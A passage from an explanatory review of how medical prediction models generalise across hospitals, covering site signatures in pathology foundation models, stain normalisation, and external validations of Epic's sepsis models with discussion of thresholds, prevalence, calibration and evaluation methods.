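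For 20 pathology models on Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and was positive for 13 of them. Even with Virchow2, 12.9% of the patches had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99.3% with Hibou-L. A general image model, included for comparison, had a higher median than 11 of the pathology models but was the worst at separating tumour from normal tissue, so a weak site signature is of little use by itself.

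Grisi and colleagues also tested whether the margin predicts loss of performance. They trained simple classifiers on datasets in which hospital and tissue type were increasingly associated, much as Zech and colleagues had varied the prevalence of pneumonia. Models with higher median margins lost less performance as the association grew. The rank correlation was 0.88 when the test patches came from the training hospitals and 0.64 at held-out hospitals, where other differences also affected the results. The original index predicted the losses at the training hospitals about as well, so the margin's main advantage is that it identifies the vulnerable patches.

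Developers may be able to weaken the signature by training the models further. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other benchmarks, with no observed trade-off. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) likewise reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366 for every model, with scores converging near 0.9. Contrastive training teaches a network to give matching images similar embeddings and other images different ones. On TCGA, however, the second paper found that a patch's neighbours shared its tissue type slightly less often after fine-tuning. Both results concern embeddings and benchmarks, so they don't establish how many diagnoses would change at a new hospital.

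### Signatures of individual slides

Some of the variation that appears to come from differences between hospitals may come from differences between individual slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient but all from Radboud. The task was to distinguish benign tissue from Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. Average accuracy was 72% to 80% when training and test patches came from the same slide, but 47% to 60% when the researchers trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth.

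The embeddings could also be used to identify which of the nine slides a patch came from, with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Slides remained easy to identify after Macenko normalisation and even conversion to greyscale. Ebbert and Della Corte conclude that the signature also lies in texture, compression artefacts and tissue structure, and that recolouring images after a model has been trained cannot remove it.

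The accuracies on new slides are also low because the mix of patterns varied so much between slides. Always answering "pattern 4" would have averaged about 46% accuracy, and four of the seven models were barely better than that. With only nine slides, a few difficult ones can also dominate the average. All the slides came from one hospital, so the study doesn't measure performance elsewhere.

### Whether normalisation is still necessary

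Wölflein and colleagues argue that good foundation models make stain normalisation obsolete for classifying whole slides. They compared 14 networks, including some trained only on everyday photographs, on nine tasks such as detecting gene mutations in tumours, always using test slides from an external source. For each network, they trained 45 models with Macenko normalisation and 45 without, and compared their AUROCs. They found no clear difference for any network. Random rotations, colour changes and other augmentations made no consistent difference either.

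The choice of network mattered much more. One task was to predict from a Camelyon17 slide whether cancer had reached the lymph node, with each of the five hospitals held out in turn. On average, UNI scored 0.01 below the best network in each comparison, while ResNet-50, trained on everyday photographs, scored 0.20 below it.

UNI also has one of the strongest site signatures. Grisi and colleagues identified the hospital from UNI's Camelyon embeddings with 99.9% accuracy, and its PathoROB index on that dataset was only 0.108. A network can therefore contain a strong site signature and still transfer better than the alternatives. De Jong, Kömen, Grisi and their colleagues examined how embeddings are arranged and what happens when the hospital predicts the label in the training data. Wölflein and colleagues instead measured how well finished models ranked slides from an external source, and whether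 recolouring the slides improved that ranking.

Their result doesn't show that staining has no effect. Howard and colleagues found that normalisation leaves much of the signature in place, which may be why it didn't help. The differences also varied considerably between tasks and training runs, which could hide a small average benefit. AUROC would not reveal a change in staining that shifted all the scores at a new hospital and made the existing alert threshold unsuitable. Wölflein and colleagues limit their claim to whole-slide classification, so it doesn't cover tasks such as outlining tumours. Howard and colleagues, working with older networks, still recommend both normalisation and augmentation.

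Controlled experiments can separate the effects of staining and scanning from those of other differences between hospitals. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* describes such experiments with seven AI models on soft tissue tumours. Foundation models, particularly UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, were robust, especially when the training data included a small number of slides with varied staining, which a laboratory could produce deliberately. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluations rarely link a change in performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain. Their protocol simulates staining conditions with measured properties, so researchers can see how a model's performance changes under each.

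## Sepsis alerts tested at different hospitals

Sepsis models use entries in a patient's record instead of images, so differences in staining and scanners don't affect them. But many of these entries exist only because a doctor or nurse ordered a test or started a treatment, and hospitals differ in when their staff do so.

### What a sepsis model computes

A sepsis model recalculates a patient's risk throughout the stay. Epic's model does this every 15 or 20 minutes, depending on the hospital, and its scores run from 0 to 100. When a score reaches a set threshold, the record system can alert the patient's doctors and nurses.

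Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. The penalty keeps the weights small during training so that chance patterns have less influence. Version 2, released in 2022, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of those before it. Hospitals can fine-tune version 2 on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic figures that, by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

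According to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the inputs to version 2 include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. They also note that the score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

To test such a model, researchers need to know which patients had sepsis and when it began. No single laboratory test shows this, so they apply a rule to the records afterwards. The tests of version 2 mostly use Sepsis-3, which requires signs of a suspected infection (usually a culture order and antibiotics) and new organ failure at around the same time. Researchers then calculate the time of onset from the record.

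### Counting a correct alert

A patient scored every 15 minutes for two days receives 192 scores. Researchers can evaluate these scores per stay or per prediction. In a per-stay evaluation, they usually check whether the highest score before sepsis began reached the threshold. If the patient never developed sepsis, they use the highest score of the whole stay. In a per-prediction evaluation, they treat every score as a separate forecast and check whether sepsis began within a set window, such as the next four hours.

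Suppose a patient's score briefly crosses the threshold 10 hours after she arrives and again at 27 hours, and she develops sepsis at 30 hours. If results are counted per stay, the model has correctly flagged one patient. If they are counted per prediction, and sepsis must follow within four hours, the score at 10 hours is a false alarm and the score at 27 hours is correct. If another patient's score stays above the threshold for five hours and he never develops sepsis, he adds one false alarm to the count per stay and about 20 to the count per prediction.

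The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the same 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system in the Boston area. It tested version 2 without local fine-tuning, at a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| Method | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per correct alert |
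|---|---|---|---|
| Per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction, eight-hour window | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that evaluating the model per stay makes it look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they used only the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which ignored any earlier false alarms. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

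Their per-prediction test was also harder. Every hour, starting two hours after arrival, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. They then calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Scoring new arrivals higher than patients who had been in hospital for days therefore did not raise the model's AUROC, even though new arrivals are more likely to develop sepsis soon.

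The better method depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If staff put flagged patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay, the count per stay is informative. The count per prediction is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to every alert. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms had silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

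The choice of method matters just as much for alerts that clinicians saw. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined version 1 of the model at two county emergency departments in Houston. It raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. Sepsis began within six hours of the alert in 550 of those 7,183 visits, a PPV of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raises the number to 2,253 and the PPV to 31.4%, but in half of those 2,253 cases, the patient already met the sepsis definition when the alert appeared.

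Sensitivity was 41.5% for the whole stay and 14.7% for the six-hour window. The lower figure excludes 1,703 patients who had sepsis but whose alert came at the wrong time. Counting them as missed reduces the sensitivity to about 10%.

### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic trained version 1 of its sepsis model on pooled data from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. The AUROC was 0.63.

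The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's healthcare policy institute (IHPI). Even if doctors responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues, citing the same test, report a sensitivity of 33% at a threshold of 6, which means the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

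Michigan's hospital operations committee chose the threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A different threshold would not have changed the AUROC.

The definition of sepsis is a more serious complication. Singh said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In his view, the model had learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. His group used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. He said the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and had little clinical meaning, but he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

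The drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what researchers counted as a correct prediction, so it doesn't show how much worse the model worked at Michigan than at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

### Predictions before and after treatment

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), shows how much timing alone can matter. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues analysed 77,582 stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They changed only which of the model's scores they counted, keeping the hospital, the sepsis definition and the threshold of 6 the same.

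| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital could look better than Epic had claimed or no better than chance, depending on the cut-off. Kamran and colleagues counted antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs of treatment. In 84.8% of stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the sepsis definition. An alert after such an order usually adds little to what clinicians already suspect.

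Version 1 of Epic's model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has started treatment. To find out how far the model depended on such decisions, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. When they excluded scores produced after the first sign of treatment, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. They attribute the larger drop to Epic's use of information about treatment. But the comparison model's AUROC fell by 0.09 without such information, so more than half of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model may reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis earlier and from less data.

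The study used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, which may also help to explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within 5 hours, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and so had far more chances to receive a high score.

### Version 1 at other hospitals

In 2023, researchers from Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University and Washington University published a comparison of nine hospitals within one network, which avoids some of the differences between separate studies. It covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers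 suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems, and that these models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

These three characteristics probably occur together, since large referral hospitals treat many patients with cancer and several other illnesses. With only nine hospitals, it is hard to tell which of the three matters most. Still, the pattern suggests that the model did worst where sepsis was most common.

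At the same threshold of 6, version 1 flagged nearly one in five patients at Michigan but only 4.9% of visits in Houston. Part of the difference comes from the patients, since the Houston figures include everyone who came to the emergency department. The Houston alert also appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. Still, a hospital that estimated its alert workload from the other's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about four.

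### Version 2 at four health systems

In the largest test of version 2, Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters (emergency department visits or hospital stays) at four American health systems after each had started using the model. Michigan and OHSU each supplied data from one large academic hospital, and MetroHealth in Cleveland supplied data from one safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. Emory's data came from six academic and community hospitals in the Atlanta area.

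Wong and colleagues used the same Sepsis-3 definition at every health system. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model flagged the patient before onset in 60% of hospital stays with sepsis.

| Health system | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| OHSU | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
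| Emory | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The AUROC varied widely, but even the lowest value, 0.82, was close to the range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests at three sites. Wong and colleagues suggest that the variation has several causes, including sicker patients at the two academic hospitals, more sepsis that began after admission, and differences in how quickly hospitals obtain blood tests. Emory's results combine six hospitals, so the model could have done worse at one of them without this being visible in the results.

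The differences in specificity greatly affect workload. To catch 60% of patients with sepsis, the model would flag about 190 of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan and about 50 at MetroHealth. OHSU had the highest PPV despite its lower AUROC, because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth.

The hospitals rank differently again when each prediction is counted separately. With a four-hour window, the AUROC was 0.75 at Michigan, 0.82 at OHSU and 0.86 at both Emory and MetroHealth. Michigan had 69 scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within four hours, compared with 60 at OHSU, 43 at MetroHealth and 24 at Emory. OHSU had the best PPV per stay but the second-worst result per prediction, partly because its patients stayed longer. The typical patient received 83 scores at OHSU and 16 at Emory, so one wrongly flagged patient at OHSU could produce many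 more false alarms than one at Emory.

The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the sensitivity falls to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

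### Carrying a threshold to another hospital

The thresholds in the table range from 14 to 37, so a threshold that works at one health system may not suit another. At Michigan, 60% of patients with sepsis reached a score of 14 before onset, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer of them. At Emory, a threshold of 14 would have caught more than 60% of sepsis cases, but it would also have flagged more than the 6% of patients without sepsis flagged at 37. Epic's suggested starting point of 25 would have caught less than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three health systems.

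Each hospital system had also fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so scores of 30 at Michigan and Emory came from models with different parameters. This makes a threshold even less likely to carry over from one to the other.

Even within one health system, the best threshold can differ between groups of patients. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the Boston area. Across all patients, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9, at which the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of encounters. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best threshold was 18, at which the model would still have flagged 36% of them.

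### Comparing the two versions

After each system switched to version 2, version 1 kept running in the background with its scores hidden from clinicians, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions on the same patients. Across the four systems, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold.

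Version 2 also lost less accuracy than version 1 when Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Clinicians saw the model's alerts, though, which might have influenced these results. An alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, and so make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But the hospitals had already used version 1 for alerts, so any effect that both versions shared would not appear as a change.

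Comparing the new results with those from 2021 is less reliable. At Michigan, sensitivity rose from 33% for version 1 in the older study to 60% for version 2 in the newer one. But in both studies the model flagged about one in five patients, and about one in eight of those had sepsis, so both versions caught roughly 20 to 25 patients in every 1,000. Sensitivity was higher in the newer study mainly because a smaller share of patients counted as having sepsis, about 41 in every 1,000, while the older figures imply nearly 70. The two studies defined sepsis differently, and the newer one also included people who went home from the emergency department.

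### Tests with and without local training

All four systems had fine-tuned version 2 before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how well the original model would have performed. In effect, they ran four internal tests, and the results still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 after local adjustment.

The Tufts study tested the original model externally. Its AUROC of 0.86 per stay is in the middle of the range for the fine-tuned versions, and at a threshold of 25 its sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 88%. So the original model can also do reasonably well by this measure. But Tuttle and colleagues used a simpler score for organ failure and selected patients' scores differently, so comparing the results cannot show how much fine-tuning contributes.

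Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from the first five months of 2023, more than most hospitals could collect. They tested it on 198,494 later encounters and hid its scores from clinicians so that its alerts could not influence the results. The AUROC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality rules and 0.85 with the CDC's. The type of hospital made little difference by comparison. With Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.88 at academic hospitals, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at critical access hospitals, which are small and rural.

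However, the overall AUROC of 0.89 pools all encounters, most of which were emergency visits by people who then went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for almost three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was only 0.75. The formula for pooled AUROCs implies that about half of the pairs behind the overall score compare one of these admitted patients with sepsis to someone without sepsis who went home. The model can rank many such pairs correctly just by identifying who is seriously ill. A hospital that wants alerts mainly for admitted patients should expect much weaker performance than the overall figure suggests.

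Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' analysis of scores from before treatment. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. They conclude that version 2 does not depend on treatment the way version 1 did. However, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which fits that conclusion less well. A summary of the PPV across all thresholds improved at the same time, so it is unclear whether the model had become less useful.

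The PPV was low in any case. It was 20% at a sensitivity of 60%, within the range that Wong and colleagues found, and it never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

### Epic's response to a poor average

Researchers from Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools in a meta-analysis covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic's other tools averaged between 0.62, for predicting missed appointments, and 0.79, for predicting patient deterioration. The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, and for three tools, including the sepsis model, they fell below Epic's published confidence intervals.

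Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. A spokesperson cited the four-system study as independent validation of the current sepsis model, which is fine-tuned locally to address variation between sites. The company said it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

Epic is right about the age of the evidence. The researchers' search ended in August 2025, before the tests at the four systems, at Mass General Brigham and at Tufts appeared, so the average of 0.65 is weak evidence of how version 2 performs. But the study that Epic cites found that performance still varied considerably after fine-tuning, and recommends local validation for that reason. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, so the older studies remain relevant to them.

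The average is also a poor guide to version 1, because the studies behind it made different choices about timing and definitions, as well as taking place at different hospitals. Kamran and colleagues obtained AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.87 at a single hospital by changing which scores they counted.

### Other sepsis models

A 2019 competition produced a clearer case of models that did badly at a new hospital. PhysioNet, which runs an annual contest for open-source medical algorithms, asked teams to predict sepsis in intensive care patients. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest and its results. The teams received the records of 40,336 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and Emory University Hospital. The organisers kept back the records of 24,819 other patients for testing, some from the same two hospital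 systems and some from a third, which they did not name.

For every hour of a patient's stay, an algorithm had to decide whether to raise an alarm. The organisers scored these decisions by their usefulness. They gave points for alarms raised between 12 hours before and 3 hours after the onset of sepsis, with the most points for alarms 6 hours before. They deducted points for false alarms and missed cases. A perfect algorithm would score 1, and one that never raised an alarm would score 0.

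In one contest, sepsis algorithms from 88 teams generally did much better at the two hospital systems that had supplied training data, Beth Israel and Emory, than at a third. Those that did well at the first two also tended to rank relatively low at the third, so a team could not have used results from the first two to pick the best algorithm for the third. Teams could submit repeated entries for scoring on test patients from Beth Israel, which may have slightly inflated the scores there. Repeated entries cannot explain why the algorithms did better at Emory than at the third system, because the organisers tested them on both only after the contest had closed.

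At the two familiar systems, algorithms with a higher AUROC also tended to have a higher usefulness score (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84). At the third, the correlation was only 0.05. Thresholds are a likely explanation, because they affect the usefulness score but not the AUROC, and the teams had chosen theirs without data from the third system. An algorithm could rank the patients there fairly well and still raise far too many alarms or hardly any.

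No team trained an algorithm on the third system's patients, so the contest cannot show whether sepsis was also harder to predict there. Most of the clinical measurements had similar distributions in all three systems. Reyna and colleagues note that algorithms typically did worse on the hidden data if they had learned how a particular hospital collects its data, such as how often its staff order a test.

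Other models seem to have transferred better. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch is a neural network that updates each patient's risk every hour. Valan and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, calls its performance across health systems strong but says such results remain uncommon. Wong and colleagues also consider the published results for Sepsis Watch generally better than those for Epic's version 2, but none of these studies compared the two models on the same patients.

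*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 34 studies of sepsis prediction models. The average AUROC was 0.913 (95% confidence interval 0.887 to 0.933). The prediction interval for a new setting was much wider, at 0.660 to 0.983.

Even this range may be optimistic. Most of the studies were retrospective, and many reused the same patients. Nine used the same public database of intensive care records, MIMIC-III. Where a study presented several models, Lee and colleagues used either its main model or the best-performing clinically relevant one. A hospital that installs a sepsis model without testing it could therefore get one that ranks its patients excellently, one that ranks them not much better than Epic's version 1 did at Michigan, or anything in between.

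## How patient mix, care routines and outcome definitions change performance

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model performed unevenly across four health systems, even though each had adjusted it to local patients and the researchers used one sepsis definition throughout. Differences in patients, sepsis rates and when staff ordered tests could each have contributed. Without a common definition, hospitals may also differ in which patients they count as having the condition.

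### Patients who resemble one another

The AUROC depends on how widely risk varies among a hospital's patients, even when a model estimates every patient's risk correctly.

Suppose a model is correctly calibrated at two hospitals. Let L = ln(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds of each predicted risk p, so a risk of 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes about −2.2. Suppose also that L follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each of two groups, with mean m₁ among patients with the condition, mean m₀ among patients without it, and the same standard deviation s in both.

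1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of having the condition at a given value of L equal the log-odds of the prevalence plus the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is how common that value is among patients with the condition, divided by how common it is among those without.
2. For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, the logarithm of this ratio is a straight line in L, with slope (m₁ − m₀) / s².
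3. Calibration requires the sum in step 1 to equal L itself. The slope must therefore be 1, which means m₁ − m₀ = s².
4. Now draw one random patient from each group. The difference between their log-odds is normal, with mean s² and standard deviation s√2. The patient with the condition scores higher whenever this difference is positive.

The probability of a positive difference is the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s / √2)

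Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The AUROC is 0.86 when s = 1.5 and 0.76 when s = 1.0.

At a prevalence of 10%, the median predicted risk at the first hospital is 25% for patients with the condition and 3.5% for those without it. At the second hospital, the medians are 15% and 6%. Every predicted risk is still correct there, so re-estimating the model's weights would not better separate patients with the condition from those without it. That would require new information about the patients.

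Distributions other than the normal would change the exact figures, but for a calibrated model at a fixed prevalence, a narrower spread of risks would still lower the AUROC. Calibration is a more demanding assumption than normality, and a hospital can check it only against its own patients' outcomes.

Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern at Mass General Brigham. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They call this "risk compression". Most intensive care patients have a high baseline risk and many already have abnormal measurements, so the model has less to distinguish them by. The AUROC per stay was also higher for patients triaged as less urgent (0.95, with 0.1% developing sepsis) than for those needing immediate care (0.74, with 18.2% developing sepsis). The model's scores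 are not calibrated risks, so the formula applies only loosely, but it would give an s of about 1.8 in the emergency department and 1.0 in intensive care.

Clinical variables may also be less predictive of sepsis in some departments than in others. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% were in its intensive care unit. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine departments. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so small departments would show fewer significant associations even if the variables were equally predictive there. Machine learning models maintained their performance across departments better than fixed-rule scores,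 whose few components were sometimes uninformative.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that a change in patients can affect either a model's AUROC or its calibration, depending on whether the model predicts from causes or from consequences. A prognostic model might use causes such as age and diabetes to predict a heart attack in the next ten years. A diabetes clinic sees more high-risk patients than a general practice. If patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in both places, the model stays calibrated but its AUROC changes. A diagnostic model predicts a disease from its consequences, such as symptoms or signs on an image. If the disease becomes more common but its symptoms and signs stay the same, the AUROC holds but the predicted risks become wrong.

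The proof for prognostic models assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for every combination of characteristics and that the new hospital has no types of patient absent from the training data. Van Amsterdam tested part of the theory on 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, and there were no data on calibration. Many real models also use both causes and consequences of the outcome as inputs. A sepsis model, for example, uses age, which can contribute to the risk, and fever, which can result from the infection.

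If the theory is right, a lower AUROC at a new hospital is not by itself a good reason to refit a prognostic model, but a change in calibration is worth investigating. Van Amsterdam adds that when both measures stay the same, the hospitals were probably too similar to provide a strong test of the model's robustness.

### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

Bayes' rule shows how the PPV depends on prevalence:

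PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, version 2 had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83% at Michigan, where 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis. Among 1,000 encounters, the model would flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and 163 of the 959 without it, a PPV of 13%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but with sepsis in only 1.8% of encounters, as at MetroHealth, it would flag about 11 of 18 with sepsis and 167 of 982 without it, a PPV of 6%.

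MetroHealth's actual PPV was 20% because its specificity was higher, at 96%, which reduces the false alarms from 167 to about 40. To separate the effects of prevalence and specificity, the table changes one at a time from Michigan's values, with sensitivity fixed at 60%.

| Health system | Published PPV | PPV if only the prevalence differed from Michigan's | PPV if only the specificity differed from Michigan's |
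|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| OHSU | 26% | 19% | 18% |
| Emory | 25% | 11% | 30% |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 6% | 39% |

OHSU's higher prevalence and higher specificity contributed about equally to its PPV advantage over Michigan. Sepsis was rarer at Emory and MetroHealth than at Michigan, which alone would have lowered their PPVs, but their higher specificity more than offset this. The two calculated columns use rounded inputs. With each system's own prevalence and specificity, the formula reproduces the published PPVs to within about two percentage points.

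Specificity also depends on which patients a hospital treats. The typical patient without sepsis stayed 0.7 days at Michigan and 1.0 day at OHSU, but only 0.2 days at Emory and MetroHealth. Many of those short-stay patients were probably not very ill, and a short stay also gives the model fewer chances to produce a high score by mistake. So the last column still reflects differences in patient mix. Holding specificity constant while changing prevalence is useful for arithmetic, but a hospital with less sepsis will usually have different patients without sepsis too. Van Amsterdam notes that reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which researchers call the spectrum effect.

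### Tests and treatments as inputs

Many inputs to a sepsis model depend on when staff order tests or start treatments. Without a blood count, for example, version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour.

Wong and colleagues excluded 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory for this reason, 15.4% at OHSU, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. At Michigan, the exclusion lowered the measured incidence of sepsis from 5.9% to 4.1%.

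Wong and colleagues note that hospitals differ in how reliably they can draw and process a blood count within an hour, because of their workflows, patient numbers and access to a laboratory. The share of patients who already have sepsis when they arrive must also matter. Although a larger share of sepsis began in the emergency department at Emory than at Michigan, fewer cases at Emory lacked a blood count. This suggests that the speed of testing explains at least part of the difference.

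The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it is calculated without the excluded patients. Two hospitals with identical patients and the same model could have equal AUROCs even if blood counts were ready after 30 minutes at one and 90 minutes at the other. But the slower hospital would have no reliable warning for some patients who would receive one at the faster hospital. Faster blood tests might help the slower hospital more than a better model would.

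Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. An order reflects a clinician's suspicion, and how strongly it predicts sepsis depends on local prescribing habits. Suppose that doctors at hospital A give early antibiotics to 80% of patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of those who will not, while doctors at hospital B give them to 90% and 30% of these groups. If 5% of patients at both hospitals develop sepsis, the risk after an antibiotic order is 30% at A and 14% at B. A model that learned this relationship at A would predict roughly twice the actual risk for these patients at B, even if the infections at both hospitals were identical.

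X-ray equipment can provide similar information. Staff use a portable machine when a patient is too unstable to travel to the radiology department. In the study by Zech and colleagues, 80% of the Mount Sinai X-rays with a recorded machine type were portable (31,838 of 39,574). A model could learn to associate portable images with pneumonia. The association would also hold at other hospitals that reserve portable machines for sicker patients, but doctors would learn from it only what staff had already recognised. At a hospital that used portable machines for everyone, the association would disappear.

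### What counts as sepsis

Hospitals usually assign billing codes after the patient has left, to claim payment. The codes depend on what clinicians wrote down and how the hospital's staff translate it, and they don't give the hour sepsis began. The BIAlert study of one hospital's departments warns that codes misclassify cases and that coding practice varies between institutions. Its own labels came from a specialist team that confirmed each sepsis case in real time.

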